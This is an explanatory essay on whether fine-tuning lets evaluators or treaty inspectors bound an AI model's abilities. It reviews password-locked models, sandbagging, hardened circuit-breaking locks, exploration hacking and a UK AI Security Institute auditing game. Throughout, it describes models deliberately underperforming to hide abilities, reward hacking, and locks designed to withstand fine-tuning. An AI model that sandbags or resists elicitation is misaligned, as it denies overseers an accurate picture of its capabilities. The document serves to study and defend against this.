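# How far an evaluator's fine-tuning can bound what an AI model is able to do

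## Lower bounds, upper bounds and what fine-tuning adds

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model is able to do, such as write working attack code or plan a laboratory procedure. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and some governments have set up institutes to run their own. An international agreement on AI would depend on them even more. Suppose two states agree not to deploy any model above some level of ability at breaking into computer networks, and that an inspector from each may test the other's models. The inspector needs an upper bound on what a model can do, but ordinary testing gives only a lower bound.

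In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), of the AI developer Anthropic, discusses a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist. Laboratories would adopt common limits based on measurements of their models, and would cross each limit only when their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Any such scheme needs a way to tell which side of a limit a model is on.

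If the model breaks into the inspector's test network, it can do at least that much, and no later test will change that. This result is a lower bound, a level of performance the model has reached in a test. An upper bound is a level that someone argues the model will not exceed under stated conditions. A failed test does not justify that claim. The model may lack the skill, but it may also have failed because the wording suited it badly, because it refused the request, or because the tester did not provide a tool the task required.

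Testers cannot try every possible prompt. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different prompts that are twenty tokens long. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, note that such strings far outnumber the particles in the known universe. The worst behaviour that a tester finds with prompts is therefore only a lower bound on the worst the model could produce.

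Developers also need upper bounds, because their safety policies justify releasing a model partly by arguing that its risk is below some level. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, used to give a rough upper bound, since a model that failed the hard tasks was presumably some way from being able to do the dangerous ones. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a post by a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, describes why this stopped working. By early 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved more than 80% of METR's suite of long tasks, which left few failures from which to estimate a limit. METR estimated that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human 12 hours, with an upper confidence limit of 60 hours. New tasks would help for a while, but for fifty tasks of 32 hours each, the human comparison runs alone would take over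 3,200 hours of specialist labour. Even a very hard benchmark gives an upper bound only if the model performs as well as it can.

### What happens in fine-tuning

Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes a language model's weights, the numbers, typically billions of them, that determine how probable each possible next token is, given the text so far. Developers first set the weights in pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Fine-tuning then adjusts them with a comparatively small amount of further data.

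In supervised fine-tuning, the tester supplies demonstrations, which are worked examples of the task done correctly. The training program runs a batch of demonstrations through the model, calculates how to adjust each weight slightly to make the demonstrated tokens more probable, and makes those adjustments. Each such round is a training step, and a run may take anywhere from a handful of steps to many thousands.

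Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The model attempts the task many times, a person or an automatic check scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This works only if some attempts at least partly succeed, because if they all fail outright, they get equal scores and training has nothing to reinforce.

Both methods require more access than prompting does. The inspector must either hold the weights or have the state that owns the model run the training for the inspector.

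### Abilities that a model has but does not show

The case for fine-tuning rests on a distinction between exhibiting an ability and possessing it, which Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) draw in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. A model exhibits an ability if it gives good responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it exhibit the ability, where "reasonable" excludes prompts that supply the ability themselves. In their example, translating single words from French to English, an instruction to imitate a professional translator is a reasonable prompt, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies the translations.

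On this definition, it is hard to show that a model lacks an ability, since the right prompt may exist but be difficult to find. The ability is hidden from a tester who does not know that prompt, but may be visible to someone else who does. For example, a state that owns a model could know exactly which instruction brings out its full skill at network intrusion, while an inspector tries hundreds of others.

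Some abilities stay hidden by accident. Greenblatt and colleagues cite earlier work in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated, which few testers would think to look for. Other abilities may stay hidden because the model is sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its true ability in a test.

A model can sandbag without scheming. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, say that future models may underperform strategically, but that developers could also cause sandbagging by mistake, for instance through a shallow attempt at unlearning that suppresses dangerous knowledge without removing it. A bad actor could also train a model to fail the test on purpose. This is the obvious worry for an inspector from a rival state, and Greenblatt and colleagues compare it to Volkswagen's concealment of its cars' high emissions.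 A model might also hold back effort on safety work, such as reviewing code for vulnerabilities. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) treats that as a separate problem from hiding a dangerous ability, and it matters less to an inspector checking a capability limit.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* offers an explanation of why training should recover abilities that prompts miss. Suppose a model does badly because it reasons that it is being tested and that a poor result would look safer. That reasoning makes the correct answer less probable, so training can fit the demonstrations better simply by removing it. "Do not sandbag" is a simple rule and should take few examples to teach, much as it takes few examples to stop a model from refusing requests. But a few worked answers cannot teach microbiology to a model that never learned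 it. A small amount of training should therefore recover a hidden ability well before it could build a missing one, and the evaluator's whole inference depends on that difference.

Most of the experimental support for the explanation comes from locked test models, which researchers have trained to hide a known ability. But Redwood Research lists several weaknesses in the argument. A tester may be able to get only a handful of demonstrations, which may be too few. Human demonstrations may also teach the model to work as a human would, even when it has a better method of its own. If the model holds back on only a few of many tasks, its training score may drop too little for training to remove the habit. With reinforcement learning, a model may also avoid ever trying its best strategies, so training can't reward them.

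### The model as it stands and the model its owner could make

"The most this model can do" has two meanings, and people who argue about fine-tuning often switch between them. It can mean the best the model would do with its present weights, under any input. We call a ceiling on this the as-is bound. It can also mean the best the model could do after further training by its owner, with whatever data, computing power and staff the owner has. We call a ceiling on this the owner's bound. The owner's bound can never be lower than the as-is bound, since the owner can leave the weights unchanged.

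When Greenblatt and colleagues say a model has an ability, they mean only the model as it stands. They say explicitly that this excludes abilities that fine-tuning could easily bring out and that anyone with the weights could exploit.

Redwood Research distinguishes two kinds of elicitation that roughly correspond to the two bounds. "Generalization-bounding" elicitation sets an upper limit on how dangerously a model might behave because something it encounters in use unlocks the behaviour. "Human-bounding" elicitation sets an upper limit on what a human adversary might achieve by fine-tuning the model, building software around it or otherwise working on it. The match is not exact because a human adversary may get a long way with clever prompts, without changing the weights. In both kinds of test, the evaluator uses a stand-in that should be at least as dangerous as what it replaces.

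Whether a team can adequately stand in for a human adversary depends on its labour and skill. Redwood Research imagines 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists, and judges that the contractors would probably outnumber the terrorists and be more skilled individually. It also concedes that no developer could assemble a stand-in for the entire machine-learning research community. In labour and skill, a state with its own advanced AI industry is much closer to that community than to a lone terrorist.

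An inspector of such a state usually needs both bounds. If the agreement restricts the models that each side deploys, the as-is bound determines whether the current model complies. But the owner keeps the weights after the inspection and can train the model further. Even if the model stays well below the limit under every possible prompt, another month of training might push it over the limit, so the inspector also needs a bound that accounts for further training.

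Fine-tuning does not measure either quantity directly. It can overestimate what the model can already do, because training sometimes teaches the model something new. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that scores rise with more data whether training brings out an existing ability or adds a new one, so accuracy and the usual learning curves do not cleanly separate the two. Taylor and colleagues encountered this problem in practice. They found that training on a single correct demonstration restored full performance in all of their sandbagging models, but sometimes raised the scores of honest models as well.

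For a cautious evaluator, overestimating what a model can do is a safer error than underestimating it. Che and colleagues liken this to the engineering practice of designing buildings for loads several times greater than they will carry. They compared fine-tuning with other attacks on 65 models derived from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, each of which had been through unlearning meant to remove hazardous biology knowledge. On 64 of them, the better of two fine-tuning methods recovered at least as much of that knowledge as the best of five prompt-based attacks. On 60 of the 65, fine-tuning also did at least as well as attacks that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had kept from most of the team.

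That is good evidence for a cautious estimate, but not a guarantee. On the original Llama model, before any unlearning, the order was reversed: the best prompt attack raised the score on the biology test from 70% to 75%, while the best attack on the model's weights or internal activity reached only 71%. An estimate can also be too high. An inspector who trains a skill into a model and then reports it as a violation makes a false accusation, which has diplomatic consequences that a company testing its own product does not face.

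The same experiment is likely to underestimate what the owner could get the model to do, because the inspector trains for only days or weeks and the owner can carry on. Kaplan notes that models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things, during the reinforcement learning stage, so they can gain a great deal of ability after pre-training. Adding ability may also take little data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes researchers who produced highly capable models by fine-tuning on as few as 1,000 examples generated by a stronger model. An owner with a stronger model in reserve could do this quickly, which would not be possible for an inspector without one. Greenblatt and colleagues add that evaluators' fine-tuning gives little information about the gains from tools, from surrounding software that lets a model act over many steps, or from very large training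 runs that teach new abilities.

### One result, several readings

In a hypothetical inspection, the agreed limit is a score of 50% on a set of network-intrusion tasks. The model scores 20% with the best prompts the inspector can devise. The inspector then fine-tunes it on 200 demonstrations, and it scores 60% on fresh tasks.

Perhaps the model could already do 60% of the tasks, and the prompts didn't reveal this, through bad luck or because the owner had trained it to hold back. It was then over the limit before the inspector fine-tuned it. Or perhaps it could do only 20% and the demonstrations taught it the rest, in which case it complied until the inspector's training put it over the limit. It may also have been able to do 40%, more than the prompts showed, and learned the other 20 points from the demonstrations, in which case it still complied before the training. It might even have been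 able to do 80%, with the training only partly overcoming its habit of holding back.

The two scores alone are not enough to decide between these. It would help to know how much information the 200 demonstrations contained that the model could not have known, which researchers have proposed measuring in bits. It would also help to know how quickly the score rose, since a jump after three examples looks more like recovery than a slow climb over all 200 does.

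Without further argument, the inspector can make only narrower claims. The original model reaches at least 20%. With 200 demonstrations and a modest amount of computing, someone can turn it into a model that reaches at least 60%, and the owning state can presumably do the same. Both figures are lower bounds. If the score had stayed at 20% after training, the inspector would have had some initial evidence for an upper bound. That evidence would have supported a bound on the model as it stands much better than a bound on what its owner might do with it next.

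## Models trained to hide an ability behind a password

To test whether fine-tuning recovers hidden abilities, researchers need a model with an ability that prompting doesn't reveal but whose full extent they know. Few natural examples exist, and it is rarely clear how much ability remains hidden in them. In 2024 Greenblatt and colleagues created such models by training them to do a task well if the prompt contained a password and badly if it did not. They then tried to restore the good performance without using the password. Because they could also measure how well the models performed with the password, they knew what a full recovery would look like.

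The idea came from *Password-locked models*, an earlier post by Roger, one of the team. Roger wanted to know whether evaluations work on a model that performs below its ability, and how well an organisation could hide what its models can do. Roger argued that as rules on powerful models tighten, a laboratory might use a password lock to show auditors a weaker model than the one its own staff use.

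### How the lock works

The construction needs a strong model and a weak one. For code and mathematics, the strong model was a specialised version of DeepSeek's open 7-billion-parameter model, and the weak one was Pythia-1B, an open model about a seventh of that size. Pythia-1B often made no real attempt at the task, so the researchers first trained it to imitate the strong model's answers. They then collected answers from both models and trained a fresh copy of the 7-billion-parameter model on the mixture.

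Let X be the distribution of problems, S(x) and W(x) the strong and weak models' answers to a problem x, and p the password. The training set is

D = { (x, y) : x ∼ X, y ∼ W(x) } ∪ { (p + x + p, y) : x ∼ X, y ∼ S(x) }

The first part of the training data pairs each problem with a weak answer. The second part puts the password before and after the problem and pairs it with a strong answer. The data contains no instruction to hide anything. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to answer like the strong model when the password is present and like Pythia-1B when it is absent. The default password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" In 80% of the weak examples, the prompt contained a wrong password, such as a remark about swordfish, so that an odd sentence alone would not trigger strong answers.

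The researchers kept the stages apart by splitting each set of problems: 10% for training the weak model, 40% for locking, 30% for unlocking and 20% for the final test. Recovery is then easy to express as a fraction:

recovery = (score after unlocking − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a model scores 10% when locked, 40% with the password and 37% after fine-tuning, fine-tuning has recovered 90% of the gap. This fraction can slightly exceed 100% if fine-tuning also teaches the model something new.

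The published version of the paper adds a check on whether prompting can recover the hidden ability as well as fine-tuning does. Greenblatt and colleagues tried putting solved problems in the prompt, guessing the password and using some simple jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions. Only prompts very close to the real password raised the score. The researchers made little effort to make the locks resist a determined search for prompts, and they do not claim that the locks would survive one.

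### What a few demonstrations recover

The experiments covered four realistic tasks and one artificial one.

| Task | Problems | Demonstrations for unlocking | Result of supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Solutions by GPT-4 | Most of the gap, often from one demonstration |
| Mathematics with written reasoning | 12,500 | Solutions by GPT-4 | Most of the gap, often from one demonstration |
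| Explaining the mistake in a piece of code | 3,726 | Reference critiques written by GPT-4 | Quick gains that stop well short of the password level |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 15,439 | The answer key | Most of the gap, after a few hundred demonstrations |
| Applying a chain of simple functions | Generated | Correct outputs | Unlocks eventually, at a speed that depends on how the lock was made |

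On the tasks with long answers, training on 512 demonstrations was not much better than training on four. This is the clearest evidence for the claim that a small amount of training brings out a hidden ability but is not enough to teach the model a new one.

Even when there was only one demonstration, the training program went over it between 256 and 1,024 times. Greenblatt and colleagues chose the number of passes that gave the best test score, so an inspector copying their method would also need a set of problems and a way to grade the answers. The training needed little computing power, with each supervised run on the long-answer tasks taking about an hour on one high-end chip.

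Training on multiple-choice questions recovered the hidden ability more slowly, probably because each example carries so little information. The answer to a four-option question carries at most two bits, and a model can memorise it. A written solution has hundreds of tokens, and the easiest way for the model to fit them is to start solving problems properly.

Fine-tuning also restored abilities in subjects that the demonstrations didn't cover. The researchers locked a model on several subjects, fine-tuned it on 512 demonstrations from only one, and tested it on the rest. In mathematics, training on algebra alone unlocked geometry and number problems about as well as training on everything. For a model locked on both code and mathematics, demonstrations of one helped unlock the other. On the multiple-choice exam, the amount of transfer varied by subject.

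More surprisingly, this still worked when each subject had its own password. The locks were less effective in that version, and the models did better without the password and less well with it, especially where the subjects were hard to tell apart. Even so, training does not seem to have worked by removing a separate rule for each subject. The authors suggest that correct answers in general may be more salient to the model than correct answers in a particular subject such as biology. If that holds for other kinds of hiding, an evaluator who cannot get demonstrations of network intrusion might still make progress with demonstrations of ordinary programming.

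### How the quality of demonstrations limits recovery

Most of these successes relied on an answer key or on demonstrations from GPT-4, a much more capable model than the one under test. To test unlocking without either, the researchers repeated the experiment with demonstrations from Llama-7B, an open model that is less capable at these tasks than the locked model. The unlocked models did better than Llama-7B but often far worse than they did with the password. More demonstrations did not close the gap, because they only trained the models to imitate a weaker model more closely.

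In 2024 Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous knowledge of weapons and for hacking skills by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues argue that their result weakens the conclusions that can be drawn from this test, because a newer model may be able to do more than an earlier one can demonstrate.

On the critique task, training the locked model on the reference critiques never brought it to the level it reached with the password, however many the researchers used. These demonstrations were correct by definition, because a critique counted as correct if it was close enough in meaning to the reference explanation of the bug, but the model could not match them. The strong critic had learned partly by reinforcement learning, which worked better on this task than imitating the reference critiques. When the researchers trained the locked model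 on the strong critic's answers instead, it came very close to full recovery. The earlier shortfall was therefore due to the demonstrations rather than the lock, since the model already had a better way of doing the task than the one they demonstrated.

Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* combines both limits in one rule. Fine-tuning on demonstrations guarantees performance up to the level the demonstrations show or the level the model is able to imitate, whichever is lower. For example, if a model trained on a grandmaster's chess moves still plays worse than a grandmaster, its true ability was probably below grandmaster level, but if it plays as well as one, its true ability may have been superhuman.

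So when a model falls short of its demonstrations after training, the argument supports a ceiling at the level of the demonstrations, not at the model's score, and even that assumes the model has no better method of its own. On the critique task, an inspector who took the score after training as the model's limit would have been wrong by a wide margin. The demonstrations set the ceiling at 100%, which doesn't rule out any score.

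An inspector therefore needs demonstrations at or above the skill level the agreement forbids. If the limit is the skill of an expert intruder, even ten thousand solutions written by competent students cannot show that a model is below that limit.

### Reinforcement learning without demonstrations

An evaluator who can't produce expert solutions may still be able to recognise them. For example, they may be able to write a program that checks whether an intrusion succeeded, even if they couldn't carry one out. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this case by training their password-locked models without good demonstrations, using only a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

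Their simplest method was expert iteration. In each of 50 rounds, the model attempted 640 problems and the researchers trained it on the 64 best answers. In another method, they had the model write two answers to each of 1,100 problems and trained it to prefer the better one, over 12 rounds. Both methods recovered most of the hidden ability to write and critique code, provided the locked model's initial attempts were good enough.

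That condition follows from the number of attempts, which is 32,000 over 50 rounds of expert iteration. If a locked model gets one problem in a hundred right, the first round should produce about six correct answers for training to build on. If it gets one in a hundred thousand right, it will more likely than not produce no correct answers in all 50 rounds.

The locked models imitated weak models of different quality, from a Pythia model with seven billion parameters down to one with 400 million. As the imitated model got worse, recovering the hidden ability became slower or failed. Pythia-1B is very bad at mathematics, so models locked to its level rarely produced a good solution, and reinforcement learning did worse on them. When the researchers locked a model to produce random tokens, reinforcement learning recovered nothing. A short round of supervised training on mediocre demonstrations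 often helped, because it gave the model enough partial successes for reinforcement learning to build on.

Roger's post had already described a small failure of this kind. Four Pythia models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters, learned to add six or fewer numbers correctly but to leave out the later numbers in longer sums unless the prompt contained the password. Reinforcement learning barely improved their accuracy on the long sums. Roger thought it might have worked on this task with more training and skill, but was confident that someone could build a similar task on which it would fail. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that some models trained to hold back kept their ability hidden through reinforcement learning, while supervised fine-tuning quickly recovered it.

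A score that stays flat during reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks an ability. Adding even a few good demonstrations can reduce the doubt, but the evaluator again has to find a source for them.

### Locks that are harder to open

Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, asked how elicitation methods compare when the lock is stronger. They built ordinary password-locked models and a hardened kind that added circuit-breaking, a form of training that disrupts a model's internal activity on chosen inputs, here prompts without the password. The two tasks were writing code and answering multiple-choice questions that tested knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction.

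On multiple choice, prompting methods recovered the ability from both kinds of model, and combining methods helped. Activation steering, which pushes the model's internal activity in a fixed direction while it runs, did not work. On the coding task, only fine-tuning recovered the hardened models' ability, and the team recommended that evaluators use it whenever they have the access. An evaluator limited to prompts might have concluded that the hardened models were poor at coding.

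More recent work has complicated that recommendation. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, confirmed the older result on larger models. They locked eleven models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on school science questions, and fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% of the performance gap in every one. They also found that a form of steering worked about as well when it set one internal quantity to the value it takes when the model answers honestly, rather than just pushing it in that direction.

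When the research team rebuilt the hardened lock, almost every attempt to open it failed. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap. The model still had the ability, since it scored within four percentage points of the original when given the password. An evaluator who took the failed fine-tuning as evidence that the ability was absent would have been wrong by nearly the full width of the gap. This was one team's reconstruction, and a longer or better-designed training run might have opened the lock, but an evaluator could not know that from the failed run alone.

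Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, fine-tuned the models that Hofstätter's team had released and found a different pattern of failures. On one ordinary password-locked model, full fine-tuning reached an average accuracy of only 28%, while putting five solved examples in the prompt reached 58%. On a second, fine-tuning reached 18%, worse than guessing among four options, while the five examples reached 51%. But on one of the supposedly harder circuit-broken models, fine-tuning reached 58% and the five examples only 27%.

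The choice of demonstrations may explain part of this. Niyigaba and colleagues drew theirs from a general exam, whereas Hofstätter's team had built the locks around weapons-related questions. If so, an inspector can't count on the easy transfer between subjects that Greenblatt's team saw in 2024. The results also varied greatly between runs, and on the first of those models the five fine-tuning runs had a spread of plus or minus 17 points around their average. An upper bound should be based on the best run, and a tester who ran the training once could have got a much lower figure than one who ran it five times and kept the best.

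These experiments support using both fine-tuning and prompting. Which one works better depends on the kind of lock, and an evaluator can't tell from the model's score while locked which kind it has.

### Whether trained locks are too easy to open

Researchers trained all of these models to hide an ability. A model that withheld an ability for its own reasons might be much harder to unlock. Taylor and colleagues, who ran a blind test on models with 70 billion parameters, qualify their own positive results by warning that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag because of goals that emerged in training or because they reason their way to it.

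The worry is reasonable because a password-locked model can follow a very simple rule, while a model with its own motives might respond to much more of the context. The locked model has also been trained directly to give strong answers on thousands of examples with the password, so those answers may be unusually easy to elicit. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge both points and add that their weak models had learned to imitate the strong ones, so reinforcement learning had partial successes to build on, which might not exist in a real case.

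They also report an odd result that supports the objection. On two of the four realistic tasks, training a locked model on the weak model's own poor answers slightly improved its score. The model could not have learned to do the task better from those answers, so almost any further training probably weakens this kind of lock a little. The effect was too small to explain the main results, but it suggests that the locks are fragile.

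Earlier research had found that fine-tuning often makes only superficial changes, which further training easily undoes. If password locks were easy to remove only for this reason, a model locked from the start of its training should be much harder to unlock. The researchers tested this with the artificial task, training very small models, of 18 million parameters, to apply chains of simple functions such as rearranging four digits. Without the password, half of the functions did nothing. Some models learned the functions first and were locked afterwards, while others learned the functions and the lock together from scratch.

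Locks added by fine-tuning were modestly easier to remove. Models locked from scratch needed two to four times as many demonstrations to reach the same level. Among models locked by fine-tuning, those trained on more locking data were harder to unlock. But a small number of demonstrations unlocked every model. The difference between the two kinds of lock has been measured in only one setting, and it is unknown whether it would stay modest in a model thousands of times larger.

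Some evidence also suggests that the password itself is not essential. In one variation, Greenblatt's team trained a model to solve mathematics problems well in English and badly in Spanish with a different notation. A few good Spanish solutions unlocked the Spanish ability, although the model had seen none during the locking. Le and colleagues used rewards to train models to underperform when the prompt suggested a test, again without a password, and their steering method recovered 95% to 101% of the performance gap. But when they tuned that method on a model whose prompt told it to underperform, it recovered almost nothing from a password-locked model, so success against one way of hiding an ability does not guarantee success against another. Le and colleagues note that they did not test sandbagging that arises naturally.

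The objection is weaker against some results than others. If the evaluator has excellent demonstrations of the same kind of task as the test, supervised training on them works directly against sandbagging, whatever the model's reason for it. Redwood Research argues that such training might remove sandbagging altogether or only stop it on tasks like those in the training data, and either is enough when the test is made up of those tasks.

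Demonstrations of one subject may not unlock another in a deceptive model. A model that learned to stop sandbagging only on programming exercises could keep sandbagging on network intrusion. Roger raised this possibility before the main experiments, noting that unlocking one task might unlock another in a password-locked model but not in a deceptive one. The impressive transfer results are therefore the least likely to apply to deceptive models, although an evaluator with few demonstrations would most want to use them.

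Roger also expected failures on locked models to be more informative than successes. If an evaluation misses a password-locked model's ability, a capable deceptive model could probably fool it too. Testers can therefore use locked models to show that an elicitation method is inadequate and to estimate how often it misses abilities, but a perfect record on these models does not show that the method would catch a model with its own motives.

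For an inspector from another state, deliberate deception by the developer is a more immediate problem than the model's motives. Greenblatt and colleagues did not try to represent a deceptive developer, and they note that one might use techniques designed to defeat fine-tuning. The state that owns the model would know in advance that the inspector planned to fine-tune it, and could try different locks on its own copies until it found one that withstood fine-tuning. The hardened model that recovered at most 19% of its hidden ability matches that situation more closely than the models that were unlocked by a single demonstration.

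## A blind test by the UK AI Security Institute

In the experiments with password-locked models, the researchers knew which models were hiding an ability and how much each could do with its password, but an inspector would know neither. In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, published an experiment that put evaluators in roughly the inspector's position.

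One team of three or four people prepared five models and chose the tasks. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were locked models based on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, came from different open models and had no lock. A second team of similar size received the models' weights and test scores, and had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which tasks. A locked model had to score at least ten percentage points higher with its password than without it on at least one task. An honest model could score at most five points below the model it came from.

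Four of the five tasks were reasoning puzzles, code completion, graduate-level science questions and tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. The fifth was a set of 78 capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model uses command-line tools to find hidden text. This task is the closest of the five to the network intrusion that an agreement might restrict.

For the first 160 person-hours, the evaluators could prompt the models, read their answers and examine their internal activity, but could not train them. For another 80 person-hours, they could also fine-tune the models on up to sixteen demonstrations written by one of Anthropic's stronger Claude models. They began this second stage without knowing how they had done in the first. Throughout, they could compare each model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a smaller model they knew to be honest. The rules did not let them compare the five models with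 one another or work out which originals they came from, because an outside inspector would usually have just one model and no trusted copy of it.

### The verdicts

The evaluators gave each model a probability of sandbagging. To win, they had to give both locked models at least 90% and all three honest models at most 50%. This rule probably led them to exaggerate their confidence.

| Model | Actual behaviour | Probability of sandbagging, before training access | Probability of sandbagging, after training access |
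|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Held back on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Held back on capture-the-flag only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

Without training the models, the evaluators classified only Oak correctly, and partly for the wrong reason, since they were most suspicious of its results on reasoning puzzles, where it was not sandbagging. They were confident that only Cedar, of the five models, should be deployed.

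Many of these mistakes came from prompting. The evaluators tried sixteen additional prompts, including jailbreaks, appeals to try harder and passages from the Psalms, and looked for surprising improvements. Honest models also improved, sometimes after reading text unrelated to the task, while Cedar gained less than the small reference model. In an earlier practice round with simpler models, the evaluators did better, mainly by reading the models' answers, because prompting was unreliable there too. They gave 91% to one of the two locked models, which made obviously deliberate mistakes, and only 49% to the other. They accused no honest model.

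With training, they classified two of the five correctly, Cedar and Maple. But they changed their verdict on Oak from right to wrong. They had run out of time to train any model on a capture-the-flag demonstration, so they trained Oak on reasoning and coding demonstrations instead. Its capture-the-flag score did not improve, and they lowered their estimate of the probability that it was sandbagging on that task from 75% to 45%. An inspector could easily make the same mistake and conclude that a model is not sandbagging because the wrong kind of fine-tuning failed to raise its score.

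### What one demonstration recovered

For each model and task they trained on, the evaluators looked for a problem that Claude reliably solved and the model reliably failed. They trained the model on Claude's solution for up to 64 passes, tested it at several points and kept the best result. They used one demonstration because they expected it to improve honest models less than sixteen demonstrations would, making the locked models easier to spot.

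| Model and task | Before training | After one demonstration | With the password | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, reasoning puzzles | 75% | 92% | 90% | 89% |
| Cedar, science questions | 37% | 54% | 45% | 49% |
| Cedar, capture-the-flag | 31% | 59% | 58% | 56% |
| Oak, capture-the-flag | 28% | 64% | 41% | 56% |
| Baobab, science questions | 55% | 65% | No password | 42% |
| Yew, science questions | 26% | 35% | No password | 30% |
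| Maple, reasoning puzzles | 91% | 91% | No password | 91% |

A single correct demonstration of the tested task raised both locked models' scores to at least the level they reached with the password, on every task where they had held back. The researchers got the Oak result only after the game, when they already knew where to look, but they believe it would have persuaded the evaluators.

Oak's results also show that the size of a jump is a poor measure of how much a model was hiding. Its score rose by 36 points, although the password raised it by only 13, so treating the whole jump as deliberate concealment would overstate the concealment nearly threefold. The original Llama model scored 56%, so the training that created Oak had apparently suppressed some ability that the password did not bring back. One demonstration also raised the original Llama model to 63%, almost exactly where Oak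 ended up.

The tic-tac-toe results are misleading for a different reason. After one demonstration, Baobab's success rate rose from 28% to 98%, although it had not been holding back. The opponent always responded to the same moves in the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves in the demonstration. In the first phase, the evaluators had put a winning game in Maple's prompt, and its success rate rose from 5% to 48%. They mistakenly took this as strong evidence of sandbagging. An inspector could make the same mistake by demonstrating an intrusion on a practice network and then testing the model on that network.

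The result for "every underperforming model" comes from two models with a common base, so it can't show how often one demonstration would be enough for other models. Taylor and colleagues give no detection rates because they had only ten models, including those in the practice round, and one team of evaluators. All their tasks had clear right answers, unlike open-ended research. They also trained the locked models directly to underperform. A model that had to reason about when to hold back might be easier to catch, because its written reasoning could reveal this, or it might adapt to resist the evaluators' fine-tuning.

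### Training on other tasks and against refusals

Because Cedar held back on most tasks, training it on one often helped with others. Training it on a single science demonstration raised its capture-the-flag score by 17 points. But when the researchers trained Oak on a reasoning puzzle, its score on those puzzles rose by seven points and its capture-the-flag score did not improve.

Taylor and Bloom report in *Auditing games for sandbagging paper* that training on a task where a model was holding back often stopped it from holding back on others, while training on tasks where it was already trying generally did not. This fits Redwood Research's explanation of why fine-tuning works, since training puts no pressure on a habit that does not affect the demonstrated answers.

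The same pattern may explain why Greenblatt and colleagues saw good transfer between subjects in 2024. They had locked their models on all of the subjects involved, so even demonstrations of algebra helped undo the lock. Roger had expected transfer to fail in deceptive models, but it also failed in Oak, an ordinary locked model that was trained to underperform on one kind of task. A state that wanted to hide its model's intrusion skills would have good reason to lock only those skills, and demonstrations of ordinary programming might then not reveal them.

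Even when training on one task improves another, the improvement is weak evidence of sandbagging. The honest reference model gained ten points on some of the reasoning puzzles after training on one coding demonstration, as much as it gained from training on a puzzle directly.

The evaluators also trained the models not to refuse requests, using about 4,000 examples of helpful answers to harmful questions. Refusals fell almost to zero, but neither locked model got better at the tasks, and most scores went down. Trying different training settings after the game did not help either. The training probably failed because Cedar and Oak had been attempting the tasks and doing them badly, not refusing them. Some earlier studies had recovered hidden abilities in this way, but Taylor and colleagues note that those studies often used examples much closer to the tested tasks.

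An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model is performing as well as it can because it answers every dangerous question. A model trained not to refuse may still be sandbagging, and in this experiment only demonstrations of the tested task reliably removed sandbagging.

### When the inspector has no correct examples

Because training on other tasks failed, an inspector needs expert-level demonstrations of the task that the agreement bans. Taylor and Bloom call this failure disappointing because correct demonstrations will probably be hard to get for many of the tasks on which evaluators want to rule out sandbagging. In the game, a stronger model wrote the demonstrations, but an inspector may be testing a model more capable than any the inspector has.

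One demonstration is a modest requirement, and a human expert might be able to write one, but it may not suit the model well. Taylor and colleagues warn that models trained to reason at length often develop their own style of reasoning, and that imitating someone else's could make them perform worse. For open-ended work, it may be impossible to write a demonstration that everyone would accept as correct. *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, AISI's summary of the experiment, adds that outside testers do not always have access to training.

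*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* partly addresses the problem. The researchers trained a capable model to sandbag on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming, then tried to recover its ability using only weaker models as supervisors. When the supervisor was moderately weaker, fine-tuning on its imperfect demonstrations recovered nearly all of the performance. When the supervisor was much weaker, the researchers also had to use reinforcement learning after the fine-tuning.

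The order matters because the weak demonstrations first break the habit of sandbagging, and reinforcement learning can then improve on them. Without the demonstrations, reinforcement learning almost always led to reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores from its supervisor without doing the task better. An inspector might therefore train the model on mediocre intrusions first and then reward better ones. That would require a reliable way to judge the attempts, and an intrusion takes many more steps than a mathematics problem.

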